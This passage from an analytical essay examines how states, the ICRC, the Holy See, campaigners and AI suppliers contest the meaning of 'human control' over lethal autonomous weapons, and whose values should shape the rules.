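When the piloted drone was more dangerous to villagers, most of the Americans in the experiment ranked the villagers' lives above having a person choose the target. Heyns thought that no number of lives saved could justify letting a machine make that choice, while Arkin thinks that if it would save lives, letting the machine choose might be a duty. We could use a larger survey to estimate more precisely how many people agree with each of them, but not to determine which of them is right.

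## Who chose the words, and what they wanted from them

Diplomats choose the words of a treaty, while campaigners, churches, the ICRC and technology companies try to influence them. Few of the people who answered these surveys will ever take part in the drafting. Most of it has taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts, which the CCW's member states set up in 2016 to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block a sentence. Its delegates argue over single nouns, which can determine whether an army may use a weapon.

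### Control or judgment?

Campaigners and many of the states that want a treaty use Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control". Some of them value such control mainly for the sake of responsibility. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that commissioned the Ipsos polls, told the group in March 2026 that responsibility and accountability can be meaningful only if human control is meaningful too. In the same statement, it welcomed a passage in the draft under which neither can be transferred to a machine (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

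The American phrase is slightly older. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, was still American policy in 2026. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper the American government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies between weapons, circumstances and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment here covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, all of which an officer can decide before launch. It doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon or approve its targets.

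The directive is stricter than the phrase suggests. Developers must test a weapon against opponents who adapt to it, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. These rules mainly serve a commander's interest in weapons that behave as intended. They also protect civilians as long as the commander intends a lawful attack, but they don't give the person under attack a right to have a human make the decision.

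Both camps worry about people who approve strikes without thinking. *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) quotes a 2018 American paper's example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses the button whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Article 36 used almost the same example to show why control has to be "meaningful", but the Americans used it to suggest that control is the wrong thing to ask for.

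The Group of Governmental Experts tried to satisfy both sides with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had to ask delegations in June 2025 whether this meant that people must always exercise judgement and control while the weapon was selecting and attacking, or whether they could sometimes do so indirectly, for instance beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that he later moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. There it could require something new instead of describing what the law already requires.

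In March 2026 the American delegation reportedly opposed the words "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgment and care". Other delegations found this too weak. Good faith concerns the commander's attitude, so an honest commander who had badly misunderstood the weapon might still satisfy the standard.

Consider again the drone that kills an infantryman in the afternoon, hours after its commander approved a target profile for a square four kilometres across. None of the drafters discussed this case, but their phrases seem to have these implications:

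| Standard | May the army use the drone this way? |
| --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Probably not, because the commander doesn't know who will be in the square by the afternoon |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Possibly, if the drone passed its tests and reviews and stays in the square |
| Good faith human judgment and care | Probably, if the commander honestly and carefully judged the attack lawful |
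| Context-appropriate judgement and control, always needed during selection and attack | No |
| Context-appropriate judgement and control, sometimes exercised beforehand | Possibly, depending on the context |

The compromise phrase can be read as either forbidding or allowing the drone, so a delegation that wants to ban it and one that wants to buy it can both accept the wording.

### Counting what delegates mention

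Riebe and colleagues analysed 43 documents to find out which values influenced these debates. Thirty-one came from the group's two meetings in 2018: working papers, statements by countries, papers from non-governmental participants, a summary report and lists of participants. The other 12 were American military sources, press releases and news articles, including interviews with the heads of robot companies and with critics of the American drone programme.

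The researchers read the documents and attached labels to passages. They took some labels from the documents themselves and some from writing on network-centric warfare, a military doctrine that links many units through fast data networks. They ended up with 23 values, not all of them moral. The seven most frequent, and one that they expected to see more often, were:

| Value | Passages |
| --- | --- |
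| Time | 77 |
| Predictability | 74 |
| Reliability | 70 |
| Productivity | 64 |
| Accountability | 58 |
| Explainability | 53 |
| Safety | 50 |
| Human intervention | 21 |

They also labelled 1,176 passages by how each described the relation between people and machines. Only 38 of these (about 3%) referred explicitly to meaningful human control, while 21% mentioned control in some other way. The states that used the full phrase were mainly supporters of a ban, such as Brazil and Pakistan. Estonia objected that people use "control" and "judgment" to mean different things, even with "meaningful" in front of them. In a joint paper, Estonia and Finland added that control can be meaningful without anyone exercising it at the moment of attack. So even in 2018, many states wanted some kind of control but disliked the campaigners' term for it.

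The ranking of values is less informative. "Time" comes first partly because the label covered general remarks about warfare and, by the researchers' own account, phrases such as "in the meantime". Human dignity and the protection of civilian lives are missing from the 23 values because the researchers put ethics and law in a separate group of broad themes, where ethics alone accounts for 395 passages. So although productivity is in the table and dignity is not, the table doesn't show that states care about one and disregard the other.

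The choice of documents also matters. Riebe and colleagues deliberately gave more space to actors who dominated the discussion, so six of the documents are American, while Russia and China have one working paper each. They warn against treating the frequencies as absolute and suggest having several people label the same texts independently to see whether they agree.

Even in a larger sample, people would mention the same value for opposite reasons. The ICRC wants predictable weapons so that users can foresee harm to civilians. A tank commander wants them so that they don't attack friendly tanks. A delegate might mention predictability to argue that it doesn't belong in a treaty. A count of mentions doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Predictability, reliability and explainability were among the six values mentioned most in the 2018 documents, yet in September 2026 a few states got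 all three words removed from the group's final report.

### States that want new law and states that don't

Russia does not object to the word "control". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law. He added that each state should decide on the form and method of control for itself. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Arkin makes a similar argument about harm, but he supports a moratorium.

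The United States also opposes a new binding treaty. Both it and Russia argue that existing law suffices, according to ThePrint. Russia accepts the word "control", which the United States rejects, but it can do so without changing its position because it defines control for itself and can always claim to have enough.

Türkiye's delegate went into more detail on the day the group adopted its report. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate said that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On Türkiye's reading, a weapon may act by itself within limits that a person has authorised in advance. The delegate also asked that the report not oblige anyone to share source code or training data, or interfere with legitimate research and industry. These are the concerns of a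 country that makes weapons, and the delegate was unusually open about them.

China said little at the September meeting. Its delegate welcomed the report, supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and hoped for a further mandate that everyone could accept. The delegate did not mention human control or any value it might serve. A country that wanted a treaty could have made the same statement as one that wanted ten more years of talks.

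At the same meeting Austria said that humans must always remain in control and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Its delegate feared that allowing many national interpretations, which is almost exactly what Russia proposes, would undermine the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states that support moving to negotiations. Seventy of them are members of the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties but not enough under a consensus rule.

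Many of these states have no prospect of leading in military AI. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty at a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023. Caribbean governments repeated the call in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African governments called for a treaty in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Riebe and colleagues describe the states that spoke up for meaningful human control in 2018 as potential targets. A government that expects to face autonomous weapons without owning any has an interest in restricting them, while a government that expects to sell them has an interest in a loose standard. These interests don't make either side insincere, but they do mean that a state's documents show which arguments it was willing to use in public and are weaker evidence of what it values.

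### The Red Cross and the Holy See

The ICRC no longer relies mainly on a general phrase about control. In a working paper for the group's last session, it recommended prohibiting weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, whereas a bridge or a house becomes a military objective only because of how someone uses it. Under these rules, the afternoon drone would be unlawful because it targets people, whether or not its commander exercised enough control. The propane tank in Zaporizhzhia would also be off limits, since it is usually a civilian object and a weapon cannot detect from its appearance when it has become a military objective.

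These proposals serve several values at once. They ban machines that target people, which matters to those worried about dignity, and they limit autonomous weapons to targets that need less interpretation, which matters to those worried about lawfulness. But they would also outlaw an autonomous weapon that could reliably recognise armed fighters, even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

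The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, bases its position on a view of human nature. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero told the group in August 2024 that machines make technical choices among options, whereas humans can decide, which takes practical wisdom and attention to the values and duties at stake. *Svatý stolec* (Di Bussolo, 2024) reports that he welcomed "control" and "judgement" in the draft but asked for a clearer shared understanding of both. In May 2026, in his first encyclical, a letter on the Church's teaching, Pope Leo XIV asked for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

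The Holy See set out its position more fully in a working paper for the CCW's conference in November 2026. RIIAL's *Santa Sede* summarises the argument in Spanish. The Holy See argues that obeying the law of war is necessary but not enough, because it leaves open whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. An act that no rule forbids can still violate the public conscience, which the Martens clause recognises. This provision of the law of war keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Even the legal tests require good faith and prudence, which the Holy See regards as irreplaceable human virtues.

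The paper's practical requirements are more exact than those in most diplomatic texts. Whoever authorises an attack must take account of the context, the weapon's limits and the foreseeable consequences. Human control must continue when communications fail. The people in charge need a real opportunity to question and refuse a recommendation, and if operations move too fast for that, nominal supervision doesn't count as control. The people who design, train, authorise and use the systems must all answer for them, and logs must record who did what.

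Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, quotes the paper's claim that moral judgement "involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people". A government can accept the practical demands without believing this. It might want reviewers to have a real opportunity to refuse because they catch errors, or because courts need someone to try. But the Holy See's other proposals depend more on its own values. It wants a moratorium now, and a ban on systems that select human targets or can be expected to cause accidental victims. The last part goes well beyond the law's proportionality test, so a diplomat who cares only about compliance would have no reason to agree to it.

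The Church also fears that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. In February 2026, its representative told the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN forum, that the burden of responsibility disappears when the weapons become the combatants (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development*, 2026). Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups supported an interfaith statement against killer robots in 2023.

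### A supplier's terms of use

A company's values became part of the dispute early in 2026. The US government pressed Anthropic, an American AI company, to revise terms that prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. OpenAI, a competitor, reportedly agreed with the Pentagon that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. The American military continued to use Claude in the war on Iran.

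In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all branches of the armed forces to make fuller use of AI and autonomy in planning, tactics and experiments. Crux reported the following month that companies reluctant to help with autonomous weapons and espionage were already facing threats.

The wording of these terms raises the same difficulties as that of a treaty. If OpenAI's clause is as reported, its effect depends on who requires human control, and when. American policy requires appropriate human judgment, and in March American diplomats were resisting the word "control", so the clause might exclude very little. Anthropic's prohibition seems firmer because it names a use, but "fully autonomous" and "human oversight" are also open to interpretation. Someone could argue that the Zaporizhzhia drone was not fully autonomous because a person picked the petrol station, or that a reviewer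 with 20 seconds per target provides oversight.

It is also unclear what authority a supplier's values should have. The most modest answer is that a company, like a person, may refuse to take part in killing that it thinks wrong. The Holy See noted in 2021 that more employees and entrepreneurs were objecting to military AI projects on ethical grounds (Ecumenical News, *Vatican speaks out in 'killer robots' debate at UN*). The right to refuse gives a supplier authority over its own work, but not over what the army does with anyone else's software.

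Suppliers also know things that their customers don't. In the trailer strike, the developers knew that their software confused trailers with armoured vehicles but left it to the commander to use it safely. Developers can act on such knowledge by forbidding uses that the software cannot handle. Their authority to do this depends on their evidence, so a company that forbids a use on these grounds should be prepared to show its test results, and to change its terms if the software becomes reliable enough.

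Neither answer makes a company a good guardian of the public's values. Nobody elected its managers, they have investors to satisfy, and they can change the terms next year. A supplier that could withdraw software mid-battle because it disapproved of an order would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to them. A government has good reason not to depend on a supplier with that power, and it can usually buy from another. Forcing an unwilling company to help would need a much stronger justification, such as a grave danger that no other supplier could meet. A supplier's refusal can slow an army and start a public argument, but it cannot replace a law that binds every supplier.

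### How a vague phrase wins agreement

People can agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reason for it. A general who wants weapons to hit the right tank, a lawyer who wants someone to be open to prosecution, and a bishop who thinks machines cannot recognise a person can all ask for human control. They would probably never agree on a text if they had to settle their reasons first. They can start writing if the phrase leaves the reasons out, and each can expect to argue for their preferred meaning later.

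In September 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that the group's report affirmed the need for real human control over these weapons and called this the decisive point, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). Türkiye had accepted the same report on the understanding that its references to control added nothing to existing law. Both were pleased with the report, but their readings of what it requires are incompatible.

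Some delegates spoke frankly about this approach. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session's fourth day, records Portugal's delegate saying that the group had more flexibility because it wasn't writing a treaty. The British delegate expected lawyers and engineers to discuss what the principles in the text meant. Switzerland, Austria and Brazil wanted more, but treated the draft as a minimum to build on.

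They had a reasonable case. Ordinary law is full of vague standards such as "reasonable care", and requiring the same amount of control for every weapon would be foolish. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than a drone above a market. But courts gradually give "reasonable care" a meaning, case by case. No court regularly examines weapon designs, so in practice each state interprets the standard for itself, which is what Russia would like.

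A rule can leave the amount of control open if it specifies the purpose of that control, because people can then work out how much the purpose requires. The phrase "context-appropriate" leaves the amount open, but states disagree about the purpose, so they cannot agree on whether a more accurate weapon needs less control.

### What the vagueness cost

These disagreements came back when the group had to turn the phrase into rules, and the states that wanted the least could block everyone else. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final report omits earlier drafts' references to the design and development of weapons, to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to ethical considerations. It mentions only international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international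 law.

In the text that remains after the cut to ethics, the purpose of control and human judgment is to ensure compliance with the law. This instrumental reason supports the wish to protect civilians from unlawful attacks, but not the belief that a lawful killing by a machine can wrong a soldier. Campaigners who care about dignity kept the demand for control but lost the passage that could have connected it with their reason for making it.

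The other deletions affect what control would consist of. Article 36's first element was predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which engineers largely determine before any soldier receives the weapon. A text that doesn't mention design, predictability or reliability leaves out much of that element. Some of the idea survives in a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects, but this requirement became weaker during the last week. The chair explained that it is difficult to ensure that someone understands a system, so the draft would ensure only that the system "can be understood". The requirement could then be met even if the commander in charge had too little training to understand the weapon.

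The chair removed another paragraph because of a dispute over one verb, and left the issue to future negotiations. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria's delegate regretted the removal because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing. It was probably a version of a passage in CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In November, states also had to replace "negotiate" with "develop" before they could agree on the next two years of work.

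The group did make one part of its text more precise. Its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people, and delegations asked what that phrase meant. In the United Nations transcript, the chair says that a particular formation the attackers have identified, for example, is a specific group, but a class of objects from which the weapon picks its own targets is not. He also confirms that the definition concerns what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the definition, because all the later provisions depend on it.

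On this reading, the drone in Zaporizhzhia was probably an autonomous weapon, because its operator identified a place and left the software to find a tank there. Delegates with very different values could accept the chair's answer because it concerned a type of weapon they could all picture, but they have not yet accepted one for "control".

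## Whose values should count

Governments have done most of the drafting, but a rule about weapons need not reflect their values. The munition from the trailer strike, for example, searches ten kilometres of road for an hour and attacks anything with the heat and outline of an armoured vehicle. To decide whether an army may use it, one could consult the citizens or soldiers of the country that launches it, the people who live along the road, or humanity as a whole. One could also hold that the answer doesn't depend on what any of these people think.

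### Five candidates and their principles

The reason for asking citizens is democratic authority, since the army acts in their name and with their money, and they can vote out a government whose wars they dislike. But in a foreign war, the people whom the weapon may kill have no vote. A town does not gain the right to dump sewage in its neighbour's river by holding a referendum, and a majority at home seems equally unable to accept risks for families abroad. The principle also gives little guidance where citizens cannot change their government. In a 2017 Ipsos poll reported in Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), Russians were more strongly opposed to autonomous weapons than any other nationality, at 69%, but their government still opposes a treaty.

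Soldiers know how often equipment fails in the rain and how much an operator can take in under fire. In Carpenter's 2013 survey of Americans, 73% of active-duty personnel opposed fully autonomous weapons. If they were judging reliability, their view deserves more weight than that of people who have never used a weapon. But someone can know how often a munition mistakes a tractor for a tank without knowing how many farmers' lives destroying a tank is worth. Soldiers also have a personal interest in the answer, because the munition may save their lives. Hardly anyone suggests consulting the enemy's soldiers, who have similar expertise as well as the experience of being targets.

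People who live along the road will bear the consequences, and many theories of fairness give people a say in decisions that affect them. But it is hard to determine everyone the munition affects. It affects the villagers, but also the fighters in the armoured vehicles, refugees who may use the road next month, and another village that the fighters will attack if nobody stops them. Not everyone affected can have a veto, because if the fighters had one, no army could defend anybody. Being affected is a good reason to be heard, but something else has to determine how much weight each claim gets.

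One argument for counting the values of all humanity is that if killing by machine denies the worth that every person has, everyone has a stake in forbidding it, including people who will never see a drone. Another is that a treaty binds even states far from any current war. But no one has clear authority to speak for humanity. Governments, churches and campaigners all claim to do so, while most of the world's eight billion people have never said what they think about autonomous weapons.

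Finally, moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Slavery, for example, was wrong even when nearly everyone in power approved of it. If realists are correct, deciding whose values count doesn't determine what is right. But people still have to find out what is right, and those who were sure they had done so have often mistaken their own interests for moral truth. Realists therefore have a good reason to check their own views against those of people in different positions.

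These principles can apply to different decisions. Before a medical trial, doctors estimate the risks, patients decide whether to take part, and a public body sets limits that neither can waive. Similarly, engineers and soldiers could estimate a weapon's error rate and citizens could decide whether to go to war, within limits that a treaty sets for everyone's sake. But unlike the patients, the people along the road bear the risk without being asked for their consent.

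### The human in "human control"

In *Locating LAWS* (2021), John Williams of Durham University argues that these people are missing even from the idea of human control. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) He thinks that scholars and diplomats have argued at length about the word "meaningful" and the word "control" while taking the word "human" for granted. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

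1. To say what control is for, and when there is enough of it, one needs some idea of what a human being is.
2. The debate takes its idea from Western philosophy, law and strategy. Its human is an individual who holds rights, reasons coolly and weighs costs against benefits, an ideal that Western thinkers modelled on white men like themselves.
3. People who understand themselves differently, or whose knowledge does not take the form of law, strategy or engineering, cannot contribute on their own terms.
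4. Many of the people likeliest to face autonomous weapons are in this position. They live in poor and insecure places, often where armies have already used drones.
5. So they have no say in where armies will use the weapons, how the weapons will operate, or what it means to hold someone accountable for them.

Williams looks for this human in three bodies of writing. In security studies, the person fit to control a weapon is an astute strategist who can keep rival powers from stumbling into war. Williams objects that this picture comes from a selective history, which treats the Cold War as a period of stability and leaves out the millions who died in proxy wars and coups, as well as the earlier colonial wars.

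In law and ethics, the human in "human control" is someone a court can hold to account. But the courts mostly belong to the countries that will use the weapons, so accountability to the people living under the weapons is, in Williams's words, "vicarious at best". In engineering, M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot, complains of "emotional rhetoric" in the debate and would rely more on certifying weapons before use than on people supervising each attack. Williams replies that dismissing opponents as emotional is a familiar way of excluding them.

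He found no interest in asking people who had lived under drones what they think about human control. These people might have views on which tasks suit an autonomous weapon, or on how much military advantage an army should give up for more control. He also complains that surveys of Americans and other Westerners are treated as showing what everyone thinks. This is true of most of the experiments, though it is a little harsh on the study of the convoy near Mosul, which recognised the need for research outside the West.

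A different idea of what a person is might change what people ask of human control over weapons. Williams points to Daoist, Confucian and Andean traditions in which people exist through their relationships with others, and in some cases with the land and the dead, rather than as separate individuals. Of the works he surveyed, only Heyns's 2017 article deliberately drew on a non-Western idea, *ubuntu*, a southern African view that people are human through one another. Williams says the article uses *ubuntu* only to support a legal right to dignity, not to challenge the framework of rights.

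He says little about what a relational account of control would require. Applied to the trailer strike, it might count the damage to a whole village as part of the wrong, not only the deaths of four or five individuals. It might also require that whoever authorises an attack can be made to face the survivors, which a pilot or commander abroad rarely has to do, however carefully they deliberate. That differs from the standards in the treaty talks, although someone who believes in individual rights could also support it.

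Williams distinguishes his argument from the charge of neocolonialism, on which he takes no position. That charge is that powerful states are developing these weapons, or writing rules about them, in ways that keep former colonies under their control. Williams is asking instead whose ideas count as knowledge. Either complaint can be true without the other. A treaty written entirely in Western legal terms might protect former colonies very well, and one that drew heavily on Andean philosophy might still not limit whom a great power could bomb.

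### Unemotional machines and "civilized" nations

Some feminist critics also focus on the ideal of the cool reasoner. Williams cites the political scientist Heather Roff, who examined the claim that machines will fight better because they are logical and detached. People have long used the same contrast between reason and emotion to rank men above women. Roff argues that once the machine is the standard, all humans seem "weak, incapable and emotional; that is, feminized". The legal scholar Emily Jones questions the sharp line between human and machine. If a soldier's equipment filters what she sees and suggests what she should do, she is partly a product of technology, so it isn't obvious that her control is purely human.

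Criticism based on race starts from the history of international law. Until the early twentieth century, European states used a "standard of civilization" to decide which peoples deserved which legal protections. Williams thinks this attitude partly survives when politicians describe terrorists as a cancer, because people who live near them can come to seem less than fully human too. A reviewer who sees people this way might spend less time on each target in such a place, and an army might accept a higher error rate there than it would at home. Investigators could check for both if armies recorded review times and the error rates they accepted.

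Roff's criticism applies well to Arkin, who counts a robot's lack of fear and anger among its main advantages, but less well to most opponents of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants humans to decide because they feel compassion and empathy and are reluctant to kill, and Asaro and Heyns make similar appeals. Williams is right that these opponents nearly always turn such appeals into claims about law and rights, but he exaggerates when he describes the human in their arguments as "a near-caricature archetype" of the rational Western man.

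### What people under drones have said

In October 2013 Rafiq ur Rehman, a schoolteacher from North Waziristan in Pakistan, told members of the US Congress about the drone strike that had killed his mother a year earlier. He said nobody had ever told him why. His 13-year-old son Zubair, whom the strike had injured, said he no longer loved blue skies, because the drones did not fly when the sky was grey.

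That drone had a human crew, so a rule that a person must approve each attack would have changed nothing for the family. The boy's fear did not depend on who or what chose the target. If someone asked him what control over drones should mean, he might talk about whether they come at all. This supports Williams's suspicion that people in the boy's position would define the problem differently.

But Western philosophers would recognise his father's complaint, which Sparrow also made on behalf of relatives in 2007. Barakat, who lost an arm in the American raid in Syria, wanted the military to accept that he and his companions were labourers. The father and Barakat could make their cases without a new theory of the human, but they needed somebody with authority to listen and answer.

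People who live under drones also disagree with one another, so the few witnesses who reached Washington cannot represent them all. Some people in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred drones to the Pakistani army. Williams adds that research on life under drones in Pakistan has had methodological shortcomings, and that researchers have tended to recast people's accounts in the terms of international law.

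### Replies to Williams

One reply is that people all over the world claim human rights, wherever those rights originated. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects the dignity inherent in every human being. Williams himself notes that Brazil, Cuba, South Africa and Sri Lanka, and Venezuela on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, have appealed to humanitarian law in the talks on autonomous weapons.

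He takes this as more evidence of how narrow the debate is, since even its critics have to use its language. That may be true of some delegates. But if he counts both agreement and disagreement with the Western view as evidence for his theory, it's hard to see what would count against it. A South African diplomat who appeals to humanitarian law may simply believe in it. To find out, one would have to compare what people say in Geneva with what they say at home, in their own languages, when no treaty is at stake.

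Many states of the global South are also leading the call for a treaty. In September 2026, Brazil called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did so on behalf of the African states, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Seven states, including Brazil, Mexico and Panama, then proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

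So the global South does have a voice in the debate. Its governments cannot overcome a veto, but that is because of the consensus rule, not because of anyone's concept of the human. Williams's claim, however, is about communities, and a government may represent them badly. Pakistan's government, for example, supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its army conducted the operations that people in the tribal areas reportedly feared more than drones.

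A third reply is that who makes a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. If it is wrong to kill a family because a sensor cannot tell a trailer from a tank, it is wrong whether a Dutch philosopher or a Yemeni farmer points it out. Williams could accept this, since he writes that existing work on human control remains significant and that he does not want to replace it. Still, who makes a claim can be a reason to check it. If everyone who helped write a standard will only ever be on the side that launches the weapons, they may all have overlooked the same thing.

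Williams's strongest claim is that researchers have asked tens of thousands of people in comfortable countries what they think about these weapons, but almost nobody has asked the people most likely to die from them. He is also right that accountability has to be to someone. Most proposals would have commanders answer to their own superiors and courts, and a treaty could also give survivors a right to an explanation and a place to complain. His deeper claim, that the concept of human control actively excludes people, is less convincing, but nobody can judge it properly until more of those people have had the chance to say what they want control to mean.

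### From public conscience to law

The Martens clause, to which the Holy See appealed, gives people's moral views a place in the law of war. The version that states adopted in 1977 lists established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience as sources of protection. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, read the clause as giving the public an explicit say about new weapons.

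The clause has a less democratic history than this suggests. Human Rights Watch explains that Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899 to end a dispute about military occupation. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of occupying armies, but smaller states feared that it would give occupiers too much authority over the population. The clause let people who resisted an occupation at least claim the protection of general principles where the treaty had no rule for them.

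Most scholars see this as a fair compromise, but Rotem Giladi calls Martens's response to Belgium's objections "power politics veiled by humanitarian rhetoric". The original text also referred to practices among "civilized nations", the standard that Williams criticises. States had dropped those words by 1977, but when they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, the ICRC welcomed the ban as a "victory of civilization over barbarity", according to its 2018 report on ethics.

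An argument from the clause to a rule about autonomous weapons has these steps:

1. No treaty rule specifically covers autonomous weapons.
2. In such cases, people remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.
3. Public conscience condemns attacks without meaningful human control.
4. So the law forbids such attacks, or at least counts against them.

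Some lawyers reject the first step of this argument, because the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon. Human Rights Watch replies that these duties cover autonomous weapons only in general terms, and that the people who wrote them could not have imagined a machine that decides when to use force.

Lawyers also disagree about how much legal weight the conclusion can carry. In a 2017 post on an ICRC blog, Robert Sparrow distinguishes three readings of the clause. Powerful states have usually preferred a narrow reading, in which the clause only reminds them that customary law still applies. Britain took this view in a 1996 case about nuclear weapons at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the clause could not make a weapon illegal by itself. On this reading, public conscience adds nothing to custom, which makes it strange that the clause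 lists them separately.

Human rights organisations often prefer a broad reading, under which a weapon is unlawful simply because it offends public conscience. This would give conscience real force, but states would have trouble knowing what the law was, since it could change whenever public opinion did.

The moderate reading uses conscience to settle doubts about existing rules, so conscience doesn't have to provide a whole rule by itself. This reading seems the most workable of the three. For example, it could help with the open question of how much a single attack can include. If public conscience clearly condemned weapons that hunt for targets unsupervised for days, that would be a reason to interpret "attack" more narrowly.

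The clause can also work indirectly, by encouraging states to write new law. Experts invoked it at an ICRC meeting on blinding lasers in 1991, and four years later the CCW's members banned those lasers before armies had widely adopted them. This is the most encouraging precedent for opponents of autonomous weapons, because it happened under the same treaty. But according to the ICRC's report, military officers' concern about the danger to their own soldiers was also critical in that debate. Many officers expect autonomous weapons, by contrast, to keep their soldiers safer.

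### Polls, governments or reasoned debate?

Polls are one way to find out what conscience requires, but they may record what people find convenient instead of what they think is right. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Carpenter argues that the clause concerns only people's moral views. She asked Americans to explain their answers in their own words. Supporters of autonomous weapons overwhelmingly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to mention moral principles. She concludes that although opinion may be split, conscience favours caution.

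The distinction is useful, but she applies it too strictly. Protecting soldiers can also be a moral reason, and Strawser thinks it may be a duty. If a mother opposes sending her son to clear a building that a robot could clear, it would be odd to say her objection has nothing to do with conscience.

Horowitz worries more about how little most people know. Survey respondents with no settled view will still give an answer, and politicians can then shape opinion by describing the weapons as necessary or dangerous. He argues only that it is too early to say what public conscience requires, and does not claim that his own experiment measured it. He thinks anyone on either side who claims to speak for humanity should have to meet a high standard of proof. According to the political science website Good Authority, opponents of a ban go further and call public opinion too fickle, divided and easy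 to manipulate to be a guide at all.

Human Rights Watch therefore looks at governments and experts as well as polls. Governments have to consider the consequences of what they say, and the General Assembly vote shows that most of them want negotiations. The ICRC has told states they must find a way to deliver on that call, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But counting governments is very different from counting people, since nearly a quarter of the world's population lives in the United States, Russia and China, which all opposed the resolution or abstained. In Russia, the Ipsos respondents and the government would also give opposite evidence about the country's conscience.

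Sparrow distrusts both majorities and experts. Pollsters have no reliable way to sample the whole world, and people who claim expertise about the ethics of new weapons tend to be citizens of the countries building them and often have close ties to the military. He proposes looking instead at what people conclude after open debate. To convince others in a debate, people have to offer reasons that others can accept, which discourages arguments from pure self-interest. He distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", which emerges from such debate.

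On his account, leaving out the people who live under drones is a mistake as well as an injustice, because we have more reason to trust a debate's conclusions when it includes more perspectives. Even a convinced moral realist can accept this practical reason for Williams's complaint.

However, debate of this kind never formally ends, and nobody has the job of announcing the result. Negotiators or a panel of philosophers could claim that their own discussions already qualify. The small online discussion among experts about movement behind a rock barely changed anyone's ranking. Sparrow's proposal is therefore a good test for criticising a supposed consensus, by asking who was absent and whether anyone had to answer them, but it is much less useful to a judge who has to rule on a weapon this year.

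### One munition, three parties

To see how much this matters in practice, suppose that 100 launches of the road-searching munition would destroy 40 armoured vehicles and, by mistake, two civilian ones. Nobody has measured the real figures. The munition works even when the enemy jams radio links. Three groups consider it.

The first is the public of a large country fighting an armed group abroad. The munition would keep the country's soldiers out of danger, but so would piloted drones, which work in most of the area. This public might prefer the autonomous weapon if it were safer for villagers, as most participants did in the American experiment about a training camp.

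The second is a village on the road. Its people may be in the two civilian vehicles. Some of them would be glad to see the armed group gone, but they did not ask for this attack and cannot vote against it.

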